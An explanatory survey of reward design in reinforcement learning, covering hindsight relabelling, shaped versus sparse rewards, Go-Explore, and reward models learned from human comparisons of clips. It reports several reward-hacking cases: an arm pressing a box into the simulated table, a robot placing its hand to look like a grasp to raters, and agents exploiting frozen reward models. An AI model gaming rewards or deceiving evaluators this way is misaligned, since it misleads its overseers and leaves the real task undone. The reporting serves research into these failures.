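The arm was a simulation of a real robot with seven joints. In the pushing task, it had to leave a box within 7 cm of a target on the table. In the sliding task, it had to hit a puck so that it stopped within 20 cm of a target beyond the arm's reach. In the pick-and-place task, it had to lift a box to within 7 cm of a point in the air. Each attempt lasted 50 steps.

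Without HER, the learning algorithm (DDPG, an off-policy method for continuous movements) solved none of the tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states helped somewhat with sliding but not with the other two tasks. With HER, the arm learned to do all three almost perfectly, based on an average of five runs. Training on eight processor cores took about two and a half hours for pushing and for pick-and-place, and six hours for sliding.

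The choice of substitute goals mattered most for sliding, which the arm mastered only when the algorithm chose positions the puck reached later in the same attempt. Four or eight substitutes per step worked best. With more than eight, performance fell because too little of the stored experience kept its original goals. HER also helped when every attempt had the same goal, although the arm learned faster when the goals varied.

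The researchers then transferred the pick-and-place policy to a physical robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm in its observations, it succeeded in all five.

The arm could exploit even this simple reward. In the pushing task, it learned to press the box into the simulated table so that the simulator's contact forces pushed the box out onto the target. The researchers had to penalize overlap between objects.

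### Distance as a reward

Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the success reward with rewards based on distance:

$$r=\lambda\,|g-s_{\text{box}}|^p-|g-s'_{\text{box}}|^p$$

Here $s_{\text{box}}$ and $s'_{\text{box}}$ are the box's positions before and after the step. With $\lambda=0$ the arm is penalised for the remaining distance, and with $\lambda=1$ it is rewarded for reducing that distance. None of the tested versions solved any of the three tasks, with or without HER. Rescaling the distances, capping large ones and encouraging the gripper to approach the object did not help either.

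They suggest two reasons. First, a policy with a smaller average distance can succeed less often. Suppose one policy always leaves the box 8 cm from the mark, while another puts it exactly on the mark 70% of the time and 30 cm away the rest of the time. With a tolerance of 7 cm, the first policy never succeeds and the second usually does. But the first has the smaller average distance, 8 cm against 9 cm, so a reward based on final distance favours it. Second, a distance reward penalises clumsy movements, which an untrained arm has to make in order to learn. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

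The result covers only simple distance rewards on three tasks. A NeurIPS reviewer asked for the same comparison on a task where shaping was known to work by itself. In a follow-up from OpenAI, *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues found a less extreme difference on a new set of tasks for the arm and for a robotic hand with 24 joints. HER did learn from distance rewards on these tasks, though it learned better from sparse ones. DDPG without HER usually learned more easily from distance rewards.

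Plappert and colleagues think sparse rewards suit HER partly because the value network only has to separate success from failure, rather than model distances and rotations precisely. They add that a distance reward favours the most direct strategy, though it may be better to grip an object properly before turning it.

HER can also save design work even when it doesn't improve the final result. In *RoboBallet*, Lai, Go and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in simulation to coordinate up to eight robot arms sharing 40 reaching tasks. They rewarded completed tasks and penalised collisions. They also created successes in hindsight by moving some tasks to points the arms had passed through. HER worked about as well as a well-tuned shaped reward, so they chose it because it was simpler.

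### Correcting the distance with pairs of attempts

*Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) argues that distance rewards fail because they create *local optima*, where every small change in behaviour lowers the reward even though a much better policy exists. In a maze, for example, the route to the goal may first lead away from it, so an agent rewarded for being close can settle in a dead end separated from the goal by a wall.

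Their method, Sibling Rivalry, uses the agent's own behaviour to find these dead ends. The agent makes two attempts from the same start at the same goal, and each attempt treats the other's final position as an "anti-goal" $\bar g$ to stay away from. If an attempt ends at $s$, its reward is

$$r'=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d(s,g)\le\delta\\ \min\big[0,\,-d(s,g)+d(s,\bar g)\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

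where $d$ is distance and $\delta$ is the tolerance for success. Suppose both attempts end in a dead end 3 metres from the goal and half a metre apart. Each gets −3 + 0.5 = −2.5. If one of them instead ends 4 metres from the goal but 3.5 metres from its sibling, it gets −0.5, even though it is further from the goal.

In that case the closer attempt would get 0, which would still pull the agent towards the dead end, so the method leaves it out of the update unless it reached the goal or ended within a chosen distance of its sibling. Once one attempt reaches the goal, the anti-goal for the other is almost the same as the goal. The two distances then cancel, so a failure gets about 0 and a success gets 1, as in the original sparse reward.

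In a simulated maze, an agent trained with Sibling Rivalry found the goal in all five runs. An agent trained with the distance reward alone never found it, and one trained with HER found it in one run of five. The HER agent apparently learned too little about reaching the actual goal from the places it reached by accident.

HER did much better on a task in which the agent had to copy a picture by switching squares on a 13-by-13 grid. Early in training, switching a square on usually makes the copy worse, so an agent rewarded for closeness to the picture learned not to switch any, much as the arm learned not to touch the box. Both HER and Sibling Rivalry overcame this problem.

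Sibling Rivalry still needs some tuning. In the longest U-shaped mazes, where almost every point on the route scores worse than the dead end, success depended strongly on the threshold for including the closer attempt.

### Returning to promising places

Another approach is to search more systematically for the first success. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue in *First return, then explore* that earlier algorithms forget how to reach promising places, or fail to get back to them because they act randomly along the way. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places it has visited, treating similar-looking game screens as one place. It picks a place from the archive, restores the game saved there, explores with random actions and adds any new places it finds. The resulting routes work only if nothing unexpected happens, so a second phase uses them as demonstrations to train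 a policy that can handle random disturbances.

On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points. The best previous algorithm had scored 11,618, and humans averaged 4,753. When the researchers defined places by the character's room, position, level and keys, Go-Explore's average rose to 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million.

The Go-Explore researchers also simulated a robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. A standard policy gradient method found no reward in a billion frames, while Go-Explore produced policies that succeeded in 99% of trials. The researchers defined the places in Go-Explore's archive partly by whether the gripper was touching or grasping the object. They used their knowledge that grasping matters to design the archive, whereas reward shaping would have used it to add a bonus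 to the reward.

### Rewards as hints

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks partial credit and other "breadcrumbs" are important in practice but should not redefine the task. He would keep the true reward unchanged and treat auxiliary rewards as hints about how to earn it. Training might rely mostly on the hints at first and then gradually shift to the true reward. A demonstration of success is another kind of hint, and Christiano hopes that future learning algorithms will learn on their own to use hints of all kinds.

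Unlike potential-based shaping, this approach doesn't restrict the form of the guidance, because the guidance is gone by the end of training. However, it doesn't guarantee that the learner will drop habits it picked up from the guidance. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to prompts. When every answer in a group fails, the method adds a hint to the prompt but leaves the reward unchanged. It removes all hints after training.

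In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) tried phasing out a shaped reward in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. They trained a main agent on only the sparse reward, alongside an auxiliary agent whose shaped reward also gave credit for steps such as gathering resources. At first, the auxiliary agent chose 95% of the actions, and the main agent learned off-policy from the results. The auxiliary agent's share then fell steadily to zero.

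Their results, averaged over ten runs, show the sparse reward that each method earned. "Short" and "long" describe how slowly the guidance faded:

| Task | Sparse reward only | Shaped reward only | Short guidance | Long guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the enemy | 3.30 | 9.99 | 11.00 | 11.00 |
| Produce combat units | 0.00 | 9.57 | 9.48 | 6.96 |
| Defeat a random opponent | −0.06 | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.57 |

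Guidance clearly helped compared with the sparse reward alone, but its advantage over the shaped reward depended on how long the guidance lasted. Short guidance was not enough for the hardest task, where long guidance did better. In the second task, though, long guidance gave the main agent a habit that came from the shaped reward, using up all the resources before producing any units. With short guidance, the agent learned to use resources and produce units at the same time.

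The guided results in the table also rely on skipping updates from games in which an agent earned no reward. Without this step, short guidance scored only 2.95 on the second task and long guidance only 0.11 on the third, though long guidance improved to 8.31 on the second. The designers had to tune a schedule instead of balancing the shaped reward against the true one.

### What hindsight needs

HER works only if the learner can reach useful goals by accident. For pick-and-place, Andrychowicz and colleagues started half the training attempts with the box already in the gripper. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) left out this head start, and HER always failed. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that HER could work without the head start if some targets were on the table and others in the air, which gave the arm easier goals to begin with.

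Long tasks make accidental success even less likely. In a pilot run for *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026), a real robot did not learn when rewarded only for completing four insertions. The main experiments instead gave a reward after each insertion.

The algorithm also needs an easy way to tell which goal an attempt achieved. For a box on a table, it can read the box's position from the simulator. This is harder when the goal is an instruction in words. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, use a large model that processes images and text to describe what a robot did in videos of its failed attempts. If the robot was told to put a green container in a bowl but put some tape there instead, the attempt counts as a success at "put the tape in the bowl". Within 160 attempts on a real arm, this raised the success rate from 0% to 56%, compared with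 22% for GRPO alone.

The judging model can be wrong, so Xu and colleagues let it label an attempt as having achieved nothing or as uncertain. Removing any of these safeguards reduced the gains. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels the failures of language models that browse websites and use software tools, and normally requires two different models to agree on each new goal. On web tasks, human raters judged 97.1% of the new labels correct.

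Writing a good email meets neither condition for a learner with no prior training. Almost every string of characters is nonsense, and relabelling a nonsense string as a success at producing that string teaches the learner nothing about what people want to read. A trained language model can already write good emails some of the time, but no simple program can recognise them the way it can check the answer to a sum. The score for each attempt therefore has to come from someone's judgment of what makes an email good.

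## A simulated backflip learned from human comparisons

Hopper is a simulated robot that is little more than one jointed leg. Anyone watching it can tell whether it has done a backflip, but a reward for backflips is awkward to write. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives a working formula that, among other things, multiplies the robot's backward rotation by a factor that rises with its height. The researchers took two hours to write it. They got a more elegant backflip in less than an hour without writing a reward. Instead, a person watched pairs of short clips of the robot and picked the better one, about 900 times.

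*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed together. They used the person's choices to train a reward model, which scored the rest of the robot's behavior. A person could in principle score all of it, but reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone would want to watch.

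### Three processes in parallel

The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the simulation, and a policy gradient method adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model currently predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from this experience, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
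3. The reward model trains on the choices collected so far, leaving out the "can't tell" answers.

The reward therefore keeps changing while the policy learns from it. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods because they had worked with changing rewards before. The standard versions of the tasks end an episode when the robot falls over or the player dies, which reveals something about the goal even to a learner that sees no reward, so the researchers also hid these endings.

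For the backflip, the 900 pairs of clips contained about 45 minutes of footage, roughly 1% of the policy's about 70 hours of simulated experience. Each choice carries at most one bit of information, the same limit as a pass-or-fail result, but a person can choose between two failures, so the choices are informative long before the first success. For example, if the robot falls flat in one clip and tips backwards before falling in the other, the second is closer to a backflip. The reward model applies what it learns from each choice to every later attempt, so the policy gets far more feedback than the person gave.

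### Turning choices into rewards

The reward model gives a number $\hat r$ to each moment of a clip, based on what the agent observed and did. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of these numbers over the two clips. Christiano and colleagues assume that a person prefers the first clip with probability

$$\hat P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to estimate scores from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. If the clips' summed scores are 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)\approx 0.73$.

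Training adjusts the reward model to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising

$$\text{loss}=-\sum\big[\mu_1\log\hat P(1\succ2)+\mu_2\log\hat P(2\succ1)\big]$$

The sum runs over all the recorded pairs. If the person chose the first clip, $\mu_1=1$ and $\mu_2=0$, and for a tie both are 0.5. In the example, choosing the first clip gives a loss of $-\log 0.73\approx0.31$, and choosing the second gives 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to $R_1$ is −0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the less likely choice changes the model's scores almost three times as strongly as the more likely one. A tie moves the two clips' sums closer together.

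The person judges whole clips, but the model produces a graded reward for every time step in them. Fitting the model to many choices at once tends to put high rewards on the steps that preferred clips have in common.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two sums. Because the two clips are equally long, adding 5 to the reward for every moment would not change any prediction. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before the policy learns from them. They also allow for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time, which turns the 73% into 71% and keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%. Otherwise, one wrong answer about an obvious pair could badly distort the rewards.

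The formula assumes that people choose by adding up the reward they see in each clip, an assumption that later research has questioned.

### Why people compared clips instead of scoring them

Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for the robots and for new behaviours such as the backflip. Someone may give a clumsy hop 6 out of 10 at the start and 3 an hour later, after seeing better ones, but would probably still prefer it to a fall.

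Comparisons also had an advantage that did not depend on human inconsistency. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the person with a program that knew the task's true reward. The program reported either which clip had earned more or the exact total for each clip. The exact totals contain more information, but on the robot tasks the reward models trained on comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied greatly in size, which made the totals hard to predict. On Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

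The researchers chose roughly the shortest clip length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to length. People need some time just to understand what they are looking at, so a single frame takes nearly as long to judge as a short clip and provides much less information. Longer clips provide more information in total but less per frame. Contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average pair.

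### Robots and Atari games

To test the method, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a reward, hid it from the learner, and scored the resulting policy with it. They compared policies trained on human choices, on choices made by a program that knew the true reward, and on the true reward itself.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the policies did slightly better on average than those trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. The exception was the Ant task, in which a four-legged robot had to move to the right. There, human feedback did significantly better than synthetic feedback. The instructions told contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright or, failing that,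 one whose centre was higher, and to use speed only to break ties. The task's reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

Seven Atari games were harder. With synthetic comparisons, the agent matched or came close to ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong, reached that level slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on Space Invaders or Breakout. People gave 5,500 comparisons per game, and on most games their feedback worked as well as the same number of synthetic comparisons or slightly worse. On Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons did not get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

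Enduro is a racing game in which the player must overtake other cars. An agent steering at random rarely does so, so the policy gradient method learned little from the game's score, or from synthetic choices based on that score. People tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their choices beat the same type of algorithm trained on the score. Its results were comparable to those of DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that could already learn the game from the score alone.

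The human results come from one run per task, while the other results are averages of three or five runs. That makes small differences between human and synthetic feedback hard to interpret. The Enduro and Ant results are more convincing because the differences there were large and matched what people were rewarding.

The backflip and two other new behaviours had no true reward to check against, so the researchers judged the results by watching. They also gave the feedback themselves. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged simulated robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, an agent playing Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour. For Atari, the researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for computing.

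### Was the learned reward better shaped?

Surprisingly, policies learned better from a reward model trained on 1,400 choices than from the reward that determined those choices. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is "perhaps" slightly better shaped, because the model gives positive rewards to all behaviour that is typically followed by high reward. For example, if a robot usually leans forward just before it speeds up, preferred clips will often contain the lean, and the model may reward leaning too. The policy would then be rewarded earlier, much as it would with a shaping potential close to the ideal value function.

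This is a reasonable conjecture, but the experiment measured only how much true reward the final policies earned. The researchers did not report testing whether the learned rewards arrived earlier, or whether this caused the improvement. The difference was small, and training on learned rewards was less stable.

The evidence that shaping helped is better for Ant and Enduro, but in those tasks the shaping came from people who preferred something other than the task's reward. Such shaping lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, so if people prefer an upright robot too strongly, the policy that earns the most learned reward may be to stand still.

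### When the feedback stops

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and found that some mattered less than expected. The full method trains several reward models on different samples of the human choices, then has people compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differ most. On some tasks, picking pairs at random worked better. Replacing clips with single frames made performance considerably worse on the robot tasks.

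In one variation, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle, the agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

The early clips come from a policy that plays badly. They can show that missing the ball is bad, but they include few examples of good attacking play, so the reward model learns only part of the goal. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no one has judged. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* explains that the reward model then has to extrapolate, and the policy learns to reach situations whose reward is overestimated. New comparisons correct this, because a person who sees two endless rallies can mark them as no better than average and prefer a clip in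 which the agent scores.

Fresh feedback does not help if the person giving it can't see the problem. In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand in front of it instead, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The reward model had correctly learned what people approved of, but those people had mistaken the trick for a real grasp. OpenAI's researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

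### Demonstrations and a frozen reward model

A person can only compare behaviour that the agent produces. If an agent never leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, none of its clips will show what lies beyond, and most pairs will be ties. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues therefore started the agent off with recordings of an expert player (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018). The agent first learned to imitate the expert, then improved using a reward model trained on comparisons. In some runs, the program also generated comparisons automatically by pairing the agent's early clips with the expert's and marking the expert's as better.

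Most of these experiments used synthetic choices based on the game score instead of a person's choices. The combination beat pure imitation in seven of nine games, and demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Without demonstrations, the agent made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. The table compares the best version, which used 6,800 comparisons plus the automatic ones, with earlier results for the same kind of agent trained on demonstrations and the full game score.

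| Game | Demonstrations and learned reward | Demonstrations and game score |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward fell furthest behind on Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface for air. The agent never learned to surface, because it gained more by shooting until it ran out of air than it lost when the game ended. Comparisons also convey the size of a reward poorly. If one clip earns 10 points, a person will pick the other clip whether it earns 11 or 100. The reward model can learn how far apart the two clips are only from other comparisons that happen to link them.

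Ibarz and colleagues then tested what happens when the feedback stops after a successful training run. They took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This did not work significantly better than the original training in any game, even though having a fully trained reward model from the first step should have made training easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it worked much worse. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the new agents had found loopholes in the reward model.

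The frozen models had learned from every comparison in the original run, so a shortage of early data cannot explain this failure as it might explain the Pong rallies. Those comparisons covered one agent's mistakes, and a new agent can make different ones. Timing was also part of the weakness, because the learned rewards matched the game score well over long stretches of play but less well from moment to moment. An agent can exploit a reward that comes slightly too early by triggering it repeatedly. When comparisons continued during training, performance sometimes dipped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, but the researchers found no lasting exploitation. Later work on language models measured how performance changes as a policy is optimized further against a fixed reward model.

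Human annotators did better than synthetic choices only on Beamrider. The contractors often tried to guide the agent, which had worked in Enduro but tended to backfire here. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball, so the agent sometimes let the ball go by to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, but this created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the agent got stuck repeating fruitless movements. The contractors made plain mistakes in 5–10% of their choices, but these did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge.

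### Learned rewards for real robots

A real robot has no game score, and nobody can run it for thousands of hours, so recent work trains the reward model mostly on existing recordings before the robot starts to practise. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. Its model uses video and text to estimate how much of a task the robot has completed. For a successful demonstration, the training target is the fraction of the recording that has passed, so a frame halfway through counts as 50% progress.

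That rule makes no sense for a failed attempt, so the model also learns to pick the better of two videos. Nobody had to label these pairs, since a success ranks above a failure at the same task, a video that matches the instruction ranks above one that doesn't, and a video played forwards ranks above one that runs partly in reverse. On recordings from new settings, training on progress alone gave a rank correlation of 0.31 with the true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and also including failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

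Liang and colleagues used the model to improve a robot arm whose existing policy succeeded 20% of the time. The model supplied the reward and detected when an attempt had succeeded, while a person only reset the scene. After at most 45 minutes of practice, the arm succeeded in 85% of trials, compared with 55% for an arm trained with a rival reward model, which often gave the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70%. Liang and colleagues also tested, in simulation, a version of the model trained on far fewer recordings. Policies trained on its rewards learned two tasks with a quarter to a half of the experience needed with a sparse reward. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related system that estimates progress by comparing pairs of images. It raised success on four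 real tasks from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts.

In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) kept people closer to the training. The researchers, at the company Physical Intelligence, had people mark each attempt at folding laundry, assembling boxes or making espresso as a success or a failure. A value function then learned to predict how many steps remained until success, with a very low value for attempts that would fail. The policy trained on all the recorded actions, each labelled as good or not depending on whether it had improved the predicted outcome enough, and at test time the researchers conditioned it on the good label. The learned score still depends on people's judgments of success and spreads them over the steps of each attempt.

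After each round of practice, Amin and colleagues retrained the value function on the new attempts, so it kept up with the changing policy. On the hardest tasks, diverse laundry and espresso, the robots completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as before this practice and failed about half as often. Human operators also corrected some mistakes during practice, but the method improved how the robots folded T-shirts and shorts even without corrections.

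These robots could already do their tasks some of the time. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) instead started from random movements and gave the robot no reward except a learned estimate of progress. The model that makes this estimate takes in video, describes what has changed, and gives a score from −100 to 100. Across 40 simulated and real tasks that the model had not seen in training, the robot reached at least 50% success on 24. When OpenAI's GPT-5 scored progress instead, the robot reached that level on only 7.

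GPT-5 mostly failed by giving high scores to unsuccessful attempts. It sometimes mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, as people had with the grasping robot in 2017. SOLE-R1 more often failed by giving low scores throughout, which gave the robot too little to learn from but did not mislead it. When Schroeder and colleagues trained their model only on expert videos and reversed versions of them, the robot exploited it far more often. A model that has seen few real failures tends to give high scores to attempts that only get near the goal.

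Other tests from scratch have been less encouraging. In *RoboStep*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 75 simulated tasks with five learned progress scores. Average success ranged from 4.4% for Robometer to 11.8% for SOLE-R1, compared with 8.8% for a sparse reward given only at the end. The different learning algorithm may explain some of the gap between this result and that of Schroeder and colleagues. Robometer's earlier success also started from a policy that already worked a fifth of the time, which is much easier than starting from scratch.

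Zhang and colleagues did better by using a model for the narrower job of deciding from images when a step is complete. Their system divides a task into steps and gives a graded reward for the current one. Average success rose to 49.0%. However, the graded rewards used exact positions and other simulator information, while the progress models had only video, so the comparison does not show that checking steps is better by itself.

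They also measured how different mistakes in the check affected success. With a perfect check, policies succeeded 94.0% of the time on a set of test tasks. Success fell to 66.0% when the check wrongly rejected 30% of completed steps, and to 21.8% when it wrongly accepted 30% of incomplete ones. After a wrong rejection the robot can try again, but a wrong acceptance gives it a bonus and moves it on to a step it is not ready for.

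## Delivery routes and what human preferences measure

When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on people's choices between clips in 2017, they assumed that people add up the reward in each clip and tend to pick the larger sum. A person might be comparing two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads straight for the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car narrowly avoids crashing and escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward, so the first clip has the larger sum. Most people would probably choose the second, because they can see that the car in the first is about to crash.

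*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people judge a clip by how far the behaviour in it departs from the best available course. This would explain how a clip of a few seconds can carry information about success much later. In chess, for example, no reward arrives before the last move, so the rewards in any clip from the middle of a game sum to zero. A good player watching the clip can still tell which side improved its position.

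### Two models of a choice

The sum of the rewards within a clip is its *partial return*. The alternative measure is *regret*, which also depends on the states where the clip starts and ends. If $V^*(s)$ is the return an agent can still get from state $s$ by acting as well as possible, then in a task without chance events the regret of a clip from $s_0$ to $s_n$ is

$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_0)-\Big(\sum r+V^*(s_n)\Big)$$

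This is the return available at the start of the clip, minus what the agent collected and what it can still get. It is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Two clips each show two steps and start 5 steps from the goal, so both have a partial return of −2 and a starting value of −5. In one clip, the agent walks away from the goal and ends 7 steps from it, so the regret is $-5-(-2-7)=4$. In the other, it walks towards the goal and ends 3 steps away, so the regret is $-5-(-2-3)=0$. The starting distance cancels in both calculations, so it doesn't affect either regret.

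Both models use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn these measures into probabilities. The partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, while the regret model predicts they will choose the walk towards the goal with probability $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or about 98%.

When chance plays a part, a bad decision can turn out well. A winning lottery ticket gives a clip a high partial return even if buying the ticket was a mistake. Knox and colleagues therefore define regret more generally in terms of decisions, leaving out luck:

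$$\text{regret}=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]=-\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $A^*$ is the optimal advantage, the action's value minus that of the best available action. The regret of buying the ticket is now the same whether or not it wins.

According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the two models agree when there are no chance events and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task. The choice of model therefore matters most for short clips cut from the middle of a long task.

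### Fifty people and a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested the models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The task was to drive a delivery van across a 10-by-10 grid. Drivers gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ended the trip. Each move took away 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Some squares also held a coin worth 1 point or a roadblock that subtracted 1.

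The participants first read instructions that presented the points as dollars and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

They designed the task so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out from most squares. That made the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that people recognise the best actions when they see them.

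The table shows how well each model predicted choices that the researchers held out when fitting it. The loss is the quantity that reward models are trained to minimise, averaged over these choices. The last column converts the loss back to a typical probability.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

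The regret model did better, but both models left much of the variation in people's choices unexplained. A separate analysis gives more direct evidence that people consider more than the reward within a clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

The researchers also used each model to learn a reward from the human choices, then calculated the best routes under that reward. With about 180 choices or more, both models always led to nearly optimal driving, though regret almost always did slightly better. With about 18 to 90 choices, regret led to nearly optimal driving more often than partial return did. The comparison favoured partial return in one way, because the researchers had collected a second batch of clip pairs solely to help that model. Without this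 batch, partial return produced policies that did worse than driving at random.

### Goals that partial return cannot tell apart

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a gamble wins $w$ or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking only if $w$ is above 10. A person who always chooses the clip with the higher return will rank a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss whether $w$ is 9 or 11, so no number of these choices can show whether the agent should gamble. A person who compares regret would rank both gambling clips, including the one that ends in a loss, above the safe clip if $w$ is 11 and below it if $w$ is 9.

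Some inconsistency in people's choices helps the partial-return model here. If people pick the worse clip more often when the difference between the clips is small, the frequency of these mistakes shows how large the difference is.

Comparing summed reward between equally long clips cannot determine whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step, even if the preferences are inconsistent. This constant can change the best policy. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, adding 2 to every step would give the agent +1 per step, and the best policy would be never to reach the goal.

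Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret are always enough to recover the best policies. They also trained each model on artificial choices that followed its own assumptions, in 100 random delivery tasks. The regret model produced nearly optimal policies more often at every amount of data. These results show that choices based on regret would be more informative, but the evidence that people choose this way comes from the 50 participants.

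### An advantage mistaken for a reward

Many systems are trained on the partial-return assumption. Under both the partial-return and regret models, a clip's total is a sum of scores $g(s_t,a_t)$ for its steps, and training fits $g$ to people's choices. Engineers call the fitted $g$ a reward, but *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that it approximates the optimal advantage $A^*$ if people compare regret.

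This mistake is useful because an agent that treats $A^*$ as its reward receives the task reward with the ideal shaping already added, and its best policies stay the same. Potential-based shaping with the optimal value function $V^*$ as the potential turns the task reward into $r+\gamma V^*(s')-V^*(s)$, which averages exactly $A^*$. In the example with two clips, a step towards the goal earns −1 point but raises the value of the state by 1, so the shaped reward is 0, while a step away earns −1 and lowers the value by 1, so the shaped reward is −2.

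The discount factor also stops mattering. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, so the best total from any state is also 0. Since every action leads to equally good prospects, the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. The people who compared the clips had already taken later consequences into account.

Knox and colleagues tested whether the benefit remains when $g$ is learned imperfectly. They fitted $g$ to 100,000 artificial choices based on regret, then ran Q-learning in 100 small grid worlds. The agent learned faster from the fitted function than from the true reward, and fastest from the exact advantage.

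This could explain why, in the 2017 work on Enduro, the agent learned better from people's choices than from the game's score. It cannot explain why artificial choices slightly outperformed the true reward on the robot tasks, because a program made those choices by comparing partial returns.

The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Developers have usually trained them to maximise the learned score of each reply separately, even though the conversation continues afterwards. If the score is a reward, this ignores later turns for no good reason. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the reply's effect on later turns, so maximising it one reply at a time is correct.

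### Loops that should not pay

A fitted function only approximates the advantage, and some errors do serious damage when an agent uses it as a reward. In the example, the correct values are 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. Adding 1.5 to both gives 1.5 and −0.5. This doesn't change comparisons between equally long clips, so a function with this error fits the data just as well. But a step away followed by a step back now earns +1, and the agent can repeat the pair forever, like the bicycle agent that rode in circles to collect its bonus.

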